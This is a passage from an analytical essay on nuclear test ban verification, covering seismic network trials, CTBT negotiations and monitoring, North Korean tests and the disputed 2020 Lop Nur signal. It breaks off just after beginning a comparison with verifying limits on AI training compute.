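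The paper also raised the idea of defining "nuclear test" so that a treaty would not cover the smallest explosions. It noted that if the permitted explosions were above a certain size, the treaty would become a threshold ban, and other countries would see that testing was continuing. The nuclear powers returned to the idea in 1994.

### Three trials of the network

The Group of Scientific Experts held its first international trial in 1984. The participants exchanged mainly Level I data, which are measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and size, that each country reads from its own records. They sent the data over the telecommunication network that the world's weather services use. According to a Conference on Disarmament report, this was the first such test to use that network regularly. The measurements are quick to send, but a seismologist in another country cannot check them against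 the original recording. In August 1986 the Soviet government proposed exchanging the recordings themselves, known as waveforms or Level II data, and the next trial included them.

After several rehearsals, the main part of the second trial ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991. Thirty-four countries supplied data for 42 days from 60 stations, 12 of which were arrays. Four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, analysed the data and compared their results. The communication links mostly worked well, but the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) also described serious problems:

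- About 20 percent of the detections arrived after the deadline.
- Analysts could not match more than half of the detections to any event.
- Only about 40 percent of the events in the final lists had been reported by all four centres.
- About half of the stations were in or near Europe, and there were very few in Africa and South America.

The uneven coverage caused some of the other problems. European stations picked up many quarry blasts too small for more distant stations to record, so analysts had nothing to match them with. The calculated positions of larger earthquakes were often some way from the plate boundaries where such earthquakes usually happen. Most of the final lists also took a day or two longer than the planned seven days. The group had still not studied how to tell explosions from earthquakes, though it knew this would be crucial to governments checking compliance with a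 treaty.

The third trial ran from 1 January 1995 to 20 February 2000. A single data centre near Washington replaced the previous four, which left no rival lists to reconcile. The main stations sent it their recordings continuously, and it requested extra data from a second set of stations when needed. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the centre reported about 50 events a day on average and usually published its checked list within three to five days. North and Stead report that by the end of the trial it had received data from more than 200 seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide facilities.

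Treaty negotiations opened in January 1994 under a mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that required the negotiators to take the group's work into account. They adopted much of the group's design, including the two sets of seismic stations and the central data centre. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the negotiators drew heavily on the group's results. Two of the three were members of the group, but the similarity between the third trial and the treaty's network supports their account.

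### The tests the nuclear powers wanted to keep

By 1994 the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia, France and the United States had suspended testing. The negotiations took place in the Conference on Disarmament, which can act only by consensus. The five recognised nuclear powers all said they wanted a comprehensive treaty, but in private meetings they discussed which "activities not prohibited" they would still be free to carry out.

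Several of them wanted to continue hydronuclear experiments, in which scientists set off a modified bomb that releases very little nuclear energy. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, reports the yields that each government had in mind. The last column of this table gives a rough seismic magnitude for each, using Murphy's formula for Nevada:

| Government | Largest test it wanted to permit | Magnitude in Nevada |
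|---|---|---|
| China | no official figure, but perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a limit | 3.7 |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | 3.1 to 3.5 |
| Russia | 10 tons | 2.3 |
| Britain | about 45 kilograms | 0.4 |
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | –0.7 |

Seismologists derived the formula from much larger explosions, so the lower figures show only that such tests would be far too weak to detect from a distance. At least in Nevada rock, even the largest tests in the table would register below magnitude 4.0, roughly the smallest event that the Office of Technology Assessment had expected a network outside the Soviet Union to identify.

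The proposed limits were based on what the weapons laboratories wanted to do. The American limit came from a safety standard that required an accidental blow to a warhead to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms of TNT. American officials therefore described this limit as "zero". France wanted a much higher limit because it had not yet perfected the computer simulations that were supposed to replace testing. Britain and France also asked for occasional larger tests to check that their weapons were safe, but the other nuclear powers did not support them, and they dropped the proposal in April 1995.

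Both sides in this debate based their arguments on the limits of detection. In 1994, people who wanted to permit hydronuclear experiments pointed out how hard it would be to verify a ban on them. From January 1995, opponents argued that permitted experiments would be hard to tell from forbidden tests and would lead to endless accusations.

Concern about verification helped narrow the treaty in one respect. Germany and Sweden wanted to ban preparations for a test as well as the test, so that governments could act before an explosion. Four of the nuclear powers and Australia objected that preparations would be hard to define, hard to distinguish from legitimate work and expensive to monitor. Sweden's ambassador agreed that this was difficult but still wanted the treaty to cover the most direct preparations. The proposal failed, and so did an Iranian proposal to close the test sites. The United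 States rejected closure because the sites were also research laboratories.

### From small tests to none

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the dispute over small tests more urgent. Under that treaty, most countries had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers had promised to work towards disarmament. In May 1995, as the treaty's initial 25-year term was ending, its members made it permanent and called for a comprehensive test ban by the end of 1996.

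China carried out a nuclear test four days later. In June, France announced it would resume testing in the Pacific, and the American defence secretary, William Perry, acknowledged that the United States was considering a limit as high as several hundred tons. Many countries without nuclear weapons felt cheated. The non-aligned members of the Conference on Disarmament said they would not accept small tests for any reason, including safety. Since the conference worked by consensus, their opposition made a treaty with a 500-ton limit very unlikely.

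On 10 August 1995 France told the conference that it would support a complete ban. President Clinton committed the United States to one the next day. Britain followed in September, China by the end of March 1996, and Russia formally in May. China still wanted an exception for peaceful explosions, but gave this up in return for a clause that allows a future review conference to reconsider the question.

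Johnson gives much of the credit for Clinton's decision to public protest. People in many countries had demonstrated against France and boycotted its goods, and American campaigners sent more than 35,000 letters and messages to the government. Johnson had coordinated Greenpeace's test ban campaign and may overrate campaigners' influence. But Clinton also had technical advice that small tests were of little use. To compensate the weapons laboratories, he set conditions that included good funding for them, a large research programme to maintain weapons without testing, and readiness to resume tests. These conditions closely resembled the safeguards that the Joint Chiefs had obtained from Kennedy in 1963.

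In 1994 the United States proposed that the treaty prohibit "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", a phrase from the Limited Test Ban Treaty. At the time it still meant to allow explosions of up to 1.8 kilograms. Australia proposed the same words in March 1995, and that August the United States began to interpret them as banning nuclear explosions of any yield. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so the agreement on zero yield rests largely on what governments said during the negotiations.

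### Why ban what nobody can detect?

A ban on every nuclear explosion covers tests far too small for a monitoring network to record. The negotiators knew this, but they had three good reasons to ban all explosions anyway.

One argument for a total ban was that a low limit would be no easier to verify. A network that cannot detect an explosion of 1.8 kilograms cannot show whether a test exceeded that limit. Any permitted yield would also mean having to measure explosions again, the problem that had caused the long dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. Under a total ban, evidence of any nuclear explosion would be enough to prove a violation, and it might come from a defector or an inspection even if no seismometer recorded the event.

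Another reason for a total ban was its effect on other countries. Clinton's *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995) presented the treaty as a way to reduce the danger of nuclear proliferation. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons were unlikely to accept a treaty that let the five nuclear powers keep improving theirs with small tests. A yield limit of several hundred tons might also have helped a new nuclear power develop weapons legally.

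The third reason was that very small tests had little military value, at least for the United States. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, examined this in the summer of 1995. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, set out what the United States could learn from tests of different sizes:

| Yield | What the United States could learn |
|---|---|
| Below about 2 kilograms | Little about reliability, because scientists must drastically alter the bomb to keep the yield so low |
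| Up to 100 tons | Something about the early stages of the explosion, but the results might mislead |
| About 500 tons | Whether boosting starts properly |
| Above 10 kilotons | Whether a repair to a seriously defective weapon works |

Boosting uses a small amount of fusion fuel to increase the yield of the fission explosion that sets off a modern warhead. JASON accepted that 500-ton tests could add to confidence in American weapons, but only if they continued indefinitely, which would turn the comprehensive treaty into another threshold treaty. The group considered maintenance and laboratory research more important, and concluded that the United States could safely accept a permanent ban. It also supported continuing experiments that use nuclear material and chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Indonesia wanted to ban laboratory tests and computer simulations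 too, but the treaty does not ban them.

This argument is strongest for tests of a few kilograms and weaker for tests of hundreds of tons, which can still escape detection in some places. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council calculated that at 100 to 200 tons a laboratory could begin to study boosting in new designs. The 1977 paper also said that tests below a kiloton could produce new warheads for torpedoes and anti-ship missiles. JASON was judging the value of such tests to a country that had already carried out more than 1,000. A less experienced country might learn more from them, which strengthens the case for a ban but also makes it more worrying that a test could be missed.

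### The International Monitoring System

By the 1990s many governments were no longer content to rely on the superpowers' instruments and wanted a network whose data they could see for themselves. The treaty therefore created the International Monitoring System (IMS), which Corden describes as 321 sites in 89 countries. The sites use four technologies:

| Technology | Stations | What the stations record |
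|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary | waves travelling through the Earth |
| Infrasound | 60 | very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough because sound travels so far in water. The radionuclide stations are the only ones that can show directly that an explosion was nuclear, although the wind may take days to carry the debris to them. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies, largely because of the Group of Scientific Experts. China also wanted the network to use satellites. The negotiators left them out but agreed that the parties could consider adding them later.

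Data pass through the system in several steps:

1. The 50 primary seismic stations send their recordings continuously by satellite to the International Data Centre in Vienna.
2. The centre uses them to detect and locate events.
3. If it needs better data on an event, it requests recordings from the auxiliary stations.
4. It combines the results with those from the other three networks and screens out events that are clearly natural.
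5. It makes the raw data and its analysis available to every party.

The centre handles monitoring but leaves verification to governments. Each government must judge for itself whether the evidence shows a breach of the treaty, and it can add information from its own satellites and seismometers. According to *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty's verification rules, the organisation's technical staff may not even state a conclusion about compliance.

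The designers aimed for a network that could detect and locate an explosion of about 1 kiloton anywhere in the world, unless it was muffled in a cavity. An unmuffled explosion of that size has a magnitude of about 3.9 by the Nevada formula and 4.5 by the Balapan formula. If a cavity weakened a 1-kiloton explosion as much as it did in the STERLING test, its magnitude by the Nevada formula would fall to about 2.1.

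The treaty does not include the 1-kiloton goal. Article IV requires the system to meet the treaty's verification needs but does not specify how small an explosion it must detect. Governments therefore settled the scope of the ban and the capability of the network separately. The ban covers even the yield that the United States had wanted to exempt, which is less than 1/500,000 of the 1-kiloton goal.

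### Inspection by vote

If monitoring leaves an event in doubt, any party can request an on-site inspection. The request must give the approximate time and place of the event, the proposed boundaries of the search area, and the evidence. The evidence can come from the IMS, a government's own technical means, or both. Some countries objected to national evidence because only a few governments had satellites and other advanced equipment, but the United States insisted on allowing it.

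The inspection procedure is fast because some traces of an explosion soon disappear. The director-general of the treaty organisation has six hours to pass the request for an inspection to the suspected country, which then has up to 72 hours to explain the event. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and at least 30 of its 51 member states must vote for an inspection for it to go ahead.

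Inspectors can search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. This is five times the area that Soviet negotiators proposed around the time of the GNOME test. An inspection can last up to 60 days, and the council can extend it by up to 70 more. The inspected country may protect military secrets unrelated to testing, which partly addresses the old Soviet complaint about espionage.

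Under the quota the United States proposed in 1963, it could have chosen up to seven suspicious Soviet events a year and inspected them without winning a vote among other countries. The CTBT sets no annual number, so governments no longer have to argue about how many earthquakes remain unidentified or save their last inspection for an emergency, as Dean had feared. But no government is guaranteed even one inspection. Compared with a quota, the CTBT protects a suspected country more if it has many allies on the council and less if it has few.

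### Forty-four ratifications

The Limited Test Ban Treaty could enter into force once the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had ratified it, but the CTBT must be ratified by all 44 countries listed in an annex. These countries all took part in the Conference on Disarmament in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. The CTBT enters into force 180 days after the last of them ratifies, so any one of them can block it indefinitely.

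The list includes India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some nuclear powers did not want to give up testing permanently while those three remained free to test. The rule reflected a concern about who would join, not about what monitors could detect. India objected to the rule and to the lack of any firm commitment to nuclear disarmament, and in August 1996 it blocked the conference from adopting the text.

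Australia then took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, where no single country had a veto. On 10 September 1996 the assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. Governments began signing two weeks later. A preparatory commission could start building the monitoring stations without waiting for the 44 ratifications. But no government can demand an inspection under the treaty until it enters into force.

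## 1996 to 2026: what the network detects and what remains in dispute

Since governments began signing the CTBT in September 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons, and none of the three had signed it. According to IPPNW, North Korea has not tested since 2017. The three countries' tests let seismologists compare the monitoring network's recordings with the governments' announcements. The disputes of 2026 are about much smaller explosions, which no government has announced and which may never have happened.

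### The tests of 1998

On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had set off three devices at once in the Rajasthan desert, with a combined yield of 55 to 60 kilotons. The trial network that preceded the IMS recorded the explosion. The US Geological Survey gave it a magnitude of 5.2, which corresponds to 10 kilotons by the Balapan formula and about 38 by the Nevada formula, so India's figure looks too high for either kind of rock. Pakistan responded with tests on 28 and 30 May, at magnitudes of about 4.8 and 4.6, which were also lower than its announced yields implied.

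India also said it had set off two devices with yields of less than a kiloton on 13 May. Seismologists found no sign of the explosions in their records, so the outside world knew about them only from India's announcement. The loose desert sand may have muffled the explosions, or they may have been much smaller than India said.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea conducted all six of its tests under the same group of mountains in the north-east of the country. The network detected all of them (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The table gives the magnitudes from the CTBTO's data centre. The lower yield in each range comes from the Balapan formula and the higher from the Nevada formula. Most published estimates fall within or close to these ranges.

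| Date | Magnitude | Yield by the two formulas (kilotons) | Radioactive xenon at IMS stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 to 1.7 | yes, in Canada, about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 to 5 | none |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 to 16 | yes, in Japan, 55 days later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 to 12 | nothing conclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 to 29 | none |
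| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 to 490 | nothing conclusive |

North Korea's 2006 test is the most informative about the network, whose designers had aimed to detect explosions of 1 kiloton. American intelligence estimated the yield at less than 1 kiloton, and only slightly more than half of the network's stations were working, yet more than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion. The network therefore exceeded its design goal before it was finished. However, North Korea had announced six days earlier that it would test, and it made no known attempt to muffle the explosion, so the result does not show that the network can detect a small test that a government is trying to hide.

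The xenon mattered because seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear. Fission produces radioactive xenon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing and can seep out through cracks in the rock. Half of any xenon-133 decays in just over five days, so only about one part in 1,400 remains after 55 days. In 2013 a station in Japan still detected enough xenon-133, along with a longer-lived form of xenon, for scientists to link the gas to the test.

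North Korea's 2009 test was several times larger than its 2006 test, but this time the rock trapped the radioactive gas and monitoring stations detected none. Seismologists could identify the event as an explosion, but the evidence that it was nuclear came from North Korea's announcement and the difficulty of assembling thousands of tons of chemical explosive inside a mountain. If North Korea had denied that the explosion was nuclear, only inspectors at the site could have settled the question.

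### How small a test the network can find

In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the network could detect unconcealed tests in hard rock down to about 100 tons across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It also concluded that nobody could be confident of hiding a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons from a completed network. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that better monitoring had since made evasion harder. It treated only two ways of disguising a test as serious possibilities: decoupling and timing the test to coincide with a mining blast.

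More recent figures differ because they answer different questions:

| Source | Kind of test | Smallest yield |
|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences, 2002 | ordinary test in hard rock, in most of the northern continents | about 100 tons |
| National Research Council, restating the 2002 finding | concealed test, with a completed network | 1 to 2 kilotons |
| Floyd, 2026 | IMS in its present state | about 500 tons |
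| Péczeli and Goodwin, 2020 | at a known test site, using records of earlier tests | a few tons or less |

Floyd's figure is higher than the Academy's partly because he was describing what an unfinished international network can do as a general rule. The IMS has to monitor the whole world roughly equally. A government can concentrate its own instruments on a few places and also use the thousands of seismometers that hundreds of institutions run to study earthquakes.

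The last figure in the table, from two researchers at the Livermore laboratory, depends on a method called waveform cross-correlation. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes how it works. Ordinary detection software looks for a moment when the ground suddenly moves more than it did just before, whatever the shape of the signal. Cross-correlation looks for a particular shape:

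1. An analyst takes the recording of a known event at one station as a template.
2. A computer slides the template along new recordings from the same station and calculates how well the shapes match at each moment.
3. When it finds a match, it calculates when the waves from an event at the same place should have reached other stations.
4. If enough of those stations also have a match at the right time, the computer lists a possible event.

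Seismic waves from two events in the same place travel through the same rock, so their recordings look alike even when one event is much weaker. In favourable conditions the method can find a signal a tenth as large as the noise. Kitov reports that it lowers the detection limit by about a factor of ten, and that in earlier trials analysts had confirmed enough extra events to lengthen the official bulletin by 50 to 70 percent. But the new event must lie within several kilometres of the old one if the station is nearby, or within tens of kilometres if it is far away. The method therefore works very well for monitoring an old test site but helps little if a government tests somewhere new.

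Decoupling raises the yield that could go undetected. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarises the National Research Council's 2012 review, which accepted the factor of 70 from the STERLING test in salt as the best on record but expected cavities in other rock to reduce the apparent yield only 20 to 40 times. If the IMS needs a signal equivalent to 500 tons, decoupling by a factor of 20 to 40 would in theory hide an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons.

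The Academy's figure of 1 to 2 kilotons is much lower than the calculated 10 to 20 kilotons for practical reasons. Kitov estimates that a 1-kiloton test needs a spherical cavity about 20 metres in radius, so the tester would have to dig out more than 30,000 cubic metres of rock without being detected by satellite. A long, tunnel-shaped cavity would be easier to dig, but it muffles an explosion by a factor of only 5 to 10. The tester cannot know beforehand how well the cavity will work, and radioactive gas may leak through cracks. In much of the world, the detection limit is also well below 500 tons. A cautious government therefore probably would not try to hide a test of 10 to 20 kilotons, but it might try to hide one of a few hundred tons.

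### Experiments near zero yield

The CTBT bans even explosions too small for any of these methods to detect, but it does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the State Department's analysis of the treaty, quoted by the National Research Council, it "prohibits only explosions, not all activities involving a release of nuclear energy". The five recognised nuclear powers interpret the treaty to ban only tests that produce a self-sustaining chain reaction.

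Physicists describe a chain reaction with a number, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. A single fission then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

fissions, which is 10 when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the reaction is supercritical and grows until the material blows apart. At a k of 1.1, one fission becomes almost 14,000 after a hundred generations, which takes about a millionth of a second.

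Weapon laboratories may use chemical explosives to compress plutonium as long as k, the neutron multiplication factor, stays below 1. An experiment in which k briefly rises above 1 breaks the treaty, even if fission releases less energy than a gram of TNT. The two kinds of experiment look the same from outside because both take place in sealed underground chambers and almost all of the seismic signal comes from the chemical explosive. Only someone with radiation detectors at the site, or access to the laboratory's data, can tell whether a government has kept the rule.

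Russian officials call the experiments at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, hydrodynamic, which would make them legal. The 2012 review reported a dispute over whether Russia considered tests with nuclear yields of up to 100 kilograms of TNT to be compatible with the treaty. It concluded that nobody without access to the site could establish by physical means whether such tests were taking place, and that the same was true of China's site at Lop Nur.

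### The Senate vote of 1999

These limits were already part of the argument when the US Senate considered the treaty. President Clinton needed 67 votes for ratification, but on 13 October 1999, after a short and mostly partisan debate, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against.

Opponents made two main objections. The first was that other countries could cheat. The CIA had recently concluded that it could not monitor very small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. The second was that the United States might need to test even if nobody cheated, because its warheads were ageing. The government had begun a programme of computer simulation and laboratory experiments to replace testing, but in 1999 the laboratory directors could not promise that it would work. Senators who held this second objection could have voted no even if they believed the network would catch every violation.

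Experience since testing stopped has weakened the objection about the stockpile. The United States has gone 34 years without a nuclear test explosion. The National Research Council found in 2012 that all the recognised nuclear powers had been able to maintain their weapons, and that Russia and China had modernised theirs. France designed a new warhead in this period. It chose a "robust" design validated in its last test series because it could not guarantee exact copies of its older warheads without testing. As the French example illustrates, a country under a test ban can confidently deploy only weapons similar to ones it has already tested, according to the council's review. This restricts governments that want a really new design, but it does not prevent them from keeping existing weapons working.

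The objection about verification has a more mixed record. Detection improved after 1999, and North Korea's first test showed that the network could detect a fraction of a kiloton. A secret programme of tests of several kilotons, which had worried American officials since the 1950s, is now very hard to imagine. But the senators were right that very small tests could escape detection, and the disputes of 2026 are about these tests. Whether that was a good reason to reject the treaty depends on how useful such tests are. The Academies offered some evidence on this, discussed below.

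### The moratorium weakens

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT. President Putin presented this as matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would not test first.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing nuclear weapons. Some people thought he meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not clear this up. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who thought that renewed American explosions would lead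 other countries to test too and help them catch up with what the United States had learned from its much longer test programme.

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' own moratoria (DiNanno 2026, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*). He said that Russia had conducted supercritical tests, and that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", and had used decoupling to hide them. He gave one date, 22 June 2020, but no yield for the explosion on that day.

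DiNanno's speech was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory, but it had voiced suspicions before. In 2019 the State Department wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not call them violations. Its report for 2020 mentioned that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from monitoring stations on Chinese territory, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM.

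China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests.

### The signal of 22 June 2020

Eleven days after DiNanno's speech, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that the explosion had taken place at 9:18 Greenwich time, with a magnitude of about 2.75. An IMS station in Kazakhstan, more than 700 kilometres from Lop Nur, recorded the signal. RCTWG (2026), a Californian earthquake and tsunami group, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996. The ground motion in 2020 was thus more than a hundred times weaker than in the smallest of those tests.

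On 6 February Floyd said for the CTBTO that its network had not detected any event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On 17 February Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave. The two statements are compatible because detecting an event is easier than identifying it. Both events were far below the 500-ton level, and Floyd said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

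Ambassador Li Song, China's representative in Vienna, nevertheless cited the first statement as refuting the American charge, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The statement does not refute the charge, because a network that can identify tests of 500 tons or more provides no evidence either way about a muffled test of 200 tons.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, examined the signal independently. It found strong P-waves compared with the S-waves, which fits an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can look the same when seismologists have only one good station, because a fault sends out stronger P-waves in some directions than in others. NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

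The location does not settle the question either, because the two positions Floyd gave are about 60 kilometres apart and NORSAR warned that it could not locate the signal's source exactly.

Kitov re-examined the IMS recordings for 21 to 23 June, using cross-correlation to search for events around Lop Nur. The official bulletin listed only one event there in those three days, a magnitude 3.9 that came 80 minutes too late and was too strong to be the alleged test. His search found 30 possible events. Most happened during the working day in places with frequent seismic activity, which suggests mining. Analysts had not yet checked them, and Kitov did not identify any as the alleged test. His results show that weak signals are common in this region, where the search found about ten a day, and that the official bulletin misses many events below magnitude 4.

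The yield formulas give only a rough estimate for a test at magnitude 2.75, because they are reliable only for much larger explosions. The Balapan formula, which suits old, hard rock, gives a yield of about 5 tons for an unmuffled explosion. If China had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been roughly 100 to 200 tons. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy interviewed in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), thought that a large cavity could hide hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. The American account is therefore physically possible, but the event could also have been a small earthquake or a mining blast, which are far more common.

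Evidence other than seismic data might help settle the dispute. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found nothing in the images that supported or disproved the charge. Other satellite images show that China has resumed drilling and construction at the site, which suggests that it wants to be able to test or to conduct legal experiments there, but not that it tested on a particular day. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic record. If it does, the accusation may be much stronger than the public evidence suggests, but that evidence alone does not prove it.

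The American government is also trying to get better at detecting muffled tests. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, which runs the country's nuclear weapons programme, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada and recorded the result with seismometers, gas samplers and other sensors. It said the experiment was meant especially to improve detection of decoupled explosions (NNSA, 2026). In the same announcement, it treated the Chinese test of 2020 as an established fact.

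### The treaty's status at the end of 2026

In February 2026, 187 countries had signed the CTBT and 178 had ratified it. By September there were 188 signatories. The CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* reports that Tonga has also ratified.

None of this brings the treaty closer to entering into force, because it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires. Of those nine countries, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Signatories still have a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and in 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers stated that a nuclear test explosion would defeat it.

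The network is nearly complete, with 307 of its 337 facilities (321 stations and 16 laboratories) certified. It depends on contributions from its members, and the United States has its own reasons to keep paying. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences noted that the IMS has stations in places where the United States could probably never put its own, and warned that American monitoring would suffer if the country lost access to the data because it had not paid its contributions.

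For now, the CTBTO can only practise inspections. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed one in Namibia, as Floyd explained in an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Some played the inspectors and others the government being inspected.

No government had openly broken the moratorium by October 2026, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty. In another speech the month before, he said that the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year, but he believed it was still exploring its options (Arms Control Association).

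### Unanswerable suspicion or successful restraint?

The accusations of 2026 support two judgements of the decision to ban tests that nobody can detect. The less favourable one is that the negotiators of 1996 created a rule that invites suspicion but provides no way to settle it. A magnitude 2.75 event that would once have interested only a few seismologists became grounds for accusing a nuclear power of cheating. The charge cannot be settled unless the United States reveals its intelligence, if it has any, or China opens its test site. An American president has used the suspected violations to justify resuming tests.

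The opposing view is that the ban has achieved its main purpose. Before 1996 the nuclear powers carried out more than 2,000 test explosions. Since then the five recognised powers have announced none, and even the American accusations concern tests with yields of at most a few hundred tons. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, argues that the ban impedes the development of more advanced warheads. The National Research Council's finding about untested designs supports this.

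Small tests can have military value. According to the 2012 review, tests below 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and 1 kiloton can help a country improve its designs and try out compact warheads. China has conducted only 45 known tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it probably has more to learn from each new test. Zhao suggested that it might want low-yield weapons for a limited war, or warheads for hypersonic missiles. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences had judged that small secret tests would add little to the threat Russia and China already posed. That judgement is less reassuring now that China is rapidly enlarging its arsenal, though the new missiles and warheads do not require tests.

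It is also hard to say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. The United States stopped testing in 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature, and its laboratories have since learned to manage without tests. Nor has the ban limited the number of weapons. DiNanno expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and China has built up this force without announcing any test.

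Even on the less favourable view, a higher limit would not obviously be better. A yield limit would bring back disputes like the one over the 150-kiloton limit. A limit set by magnitude, like the one Eisenhower proposed in 1960, would avoid them. But under a limit of magnitude 3.5, the 2020 event would have been legal whatever caused it, and by the Balapan formula and the usual estimates for cavities in rock, a government could legally test muffled bombs of 1 to 2 kilotons. Such a limit would end the arguments over the tests that the United States now complains about by allowing them, along with larger ones.

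The ban has probably restrained the tests that matter most, but it has also led to disputes that seismology cannot resolve. These disputes are worse than they needed to be because the inspections meant to deal with doubtful events do not exist yet. Even inspections might not settle every case, since inspectors would need 30 votes on the Executive Council to go at all and might find little six years after a very small explosion.

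Governments could give each other access to their nuclear sites without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors, which would show whether a self-sustaining chain reaction had occurred. In October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

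## 2023 to 2026: what can be checked about AI development, and where proposals draw the line

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit AI development, most of which would limit computation. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips to gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference is the running of a finished model, for example to answer a question.

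Governments worry about what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The drafts therefore use training compute as a stand-in for those abilities, much as test ban negotiators used seismic magnitude as a stand-in for yield. The table lists what an outside party might want to know about AI development, roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

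| What to check | Main evidence | Access needed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | satellite images, electricity use | none for satellites, utility records for electricity | available |
| Number of chips | production and sales records, inspections | chip makers' records, entry to sites | partly available |
| Computation in a training run | activity logs, sensors, repeated calculations | equipment inside the data centre | in development |
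| Purpose of a run | training code and data, interviews | developers' trade secrets | hypothetical between rival states |
| What a model can do | tests of the model | the model itself | available with a willing developer, in development between rivals |
| How people use a model | prompts and outputs | every running copy | partial within companies, hypothetical between states |

### Data centres and electricity

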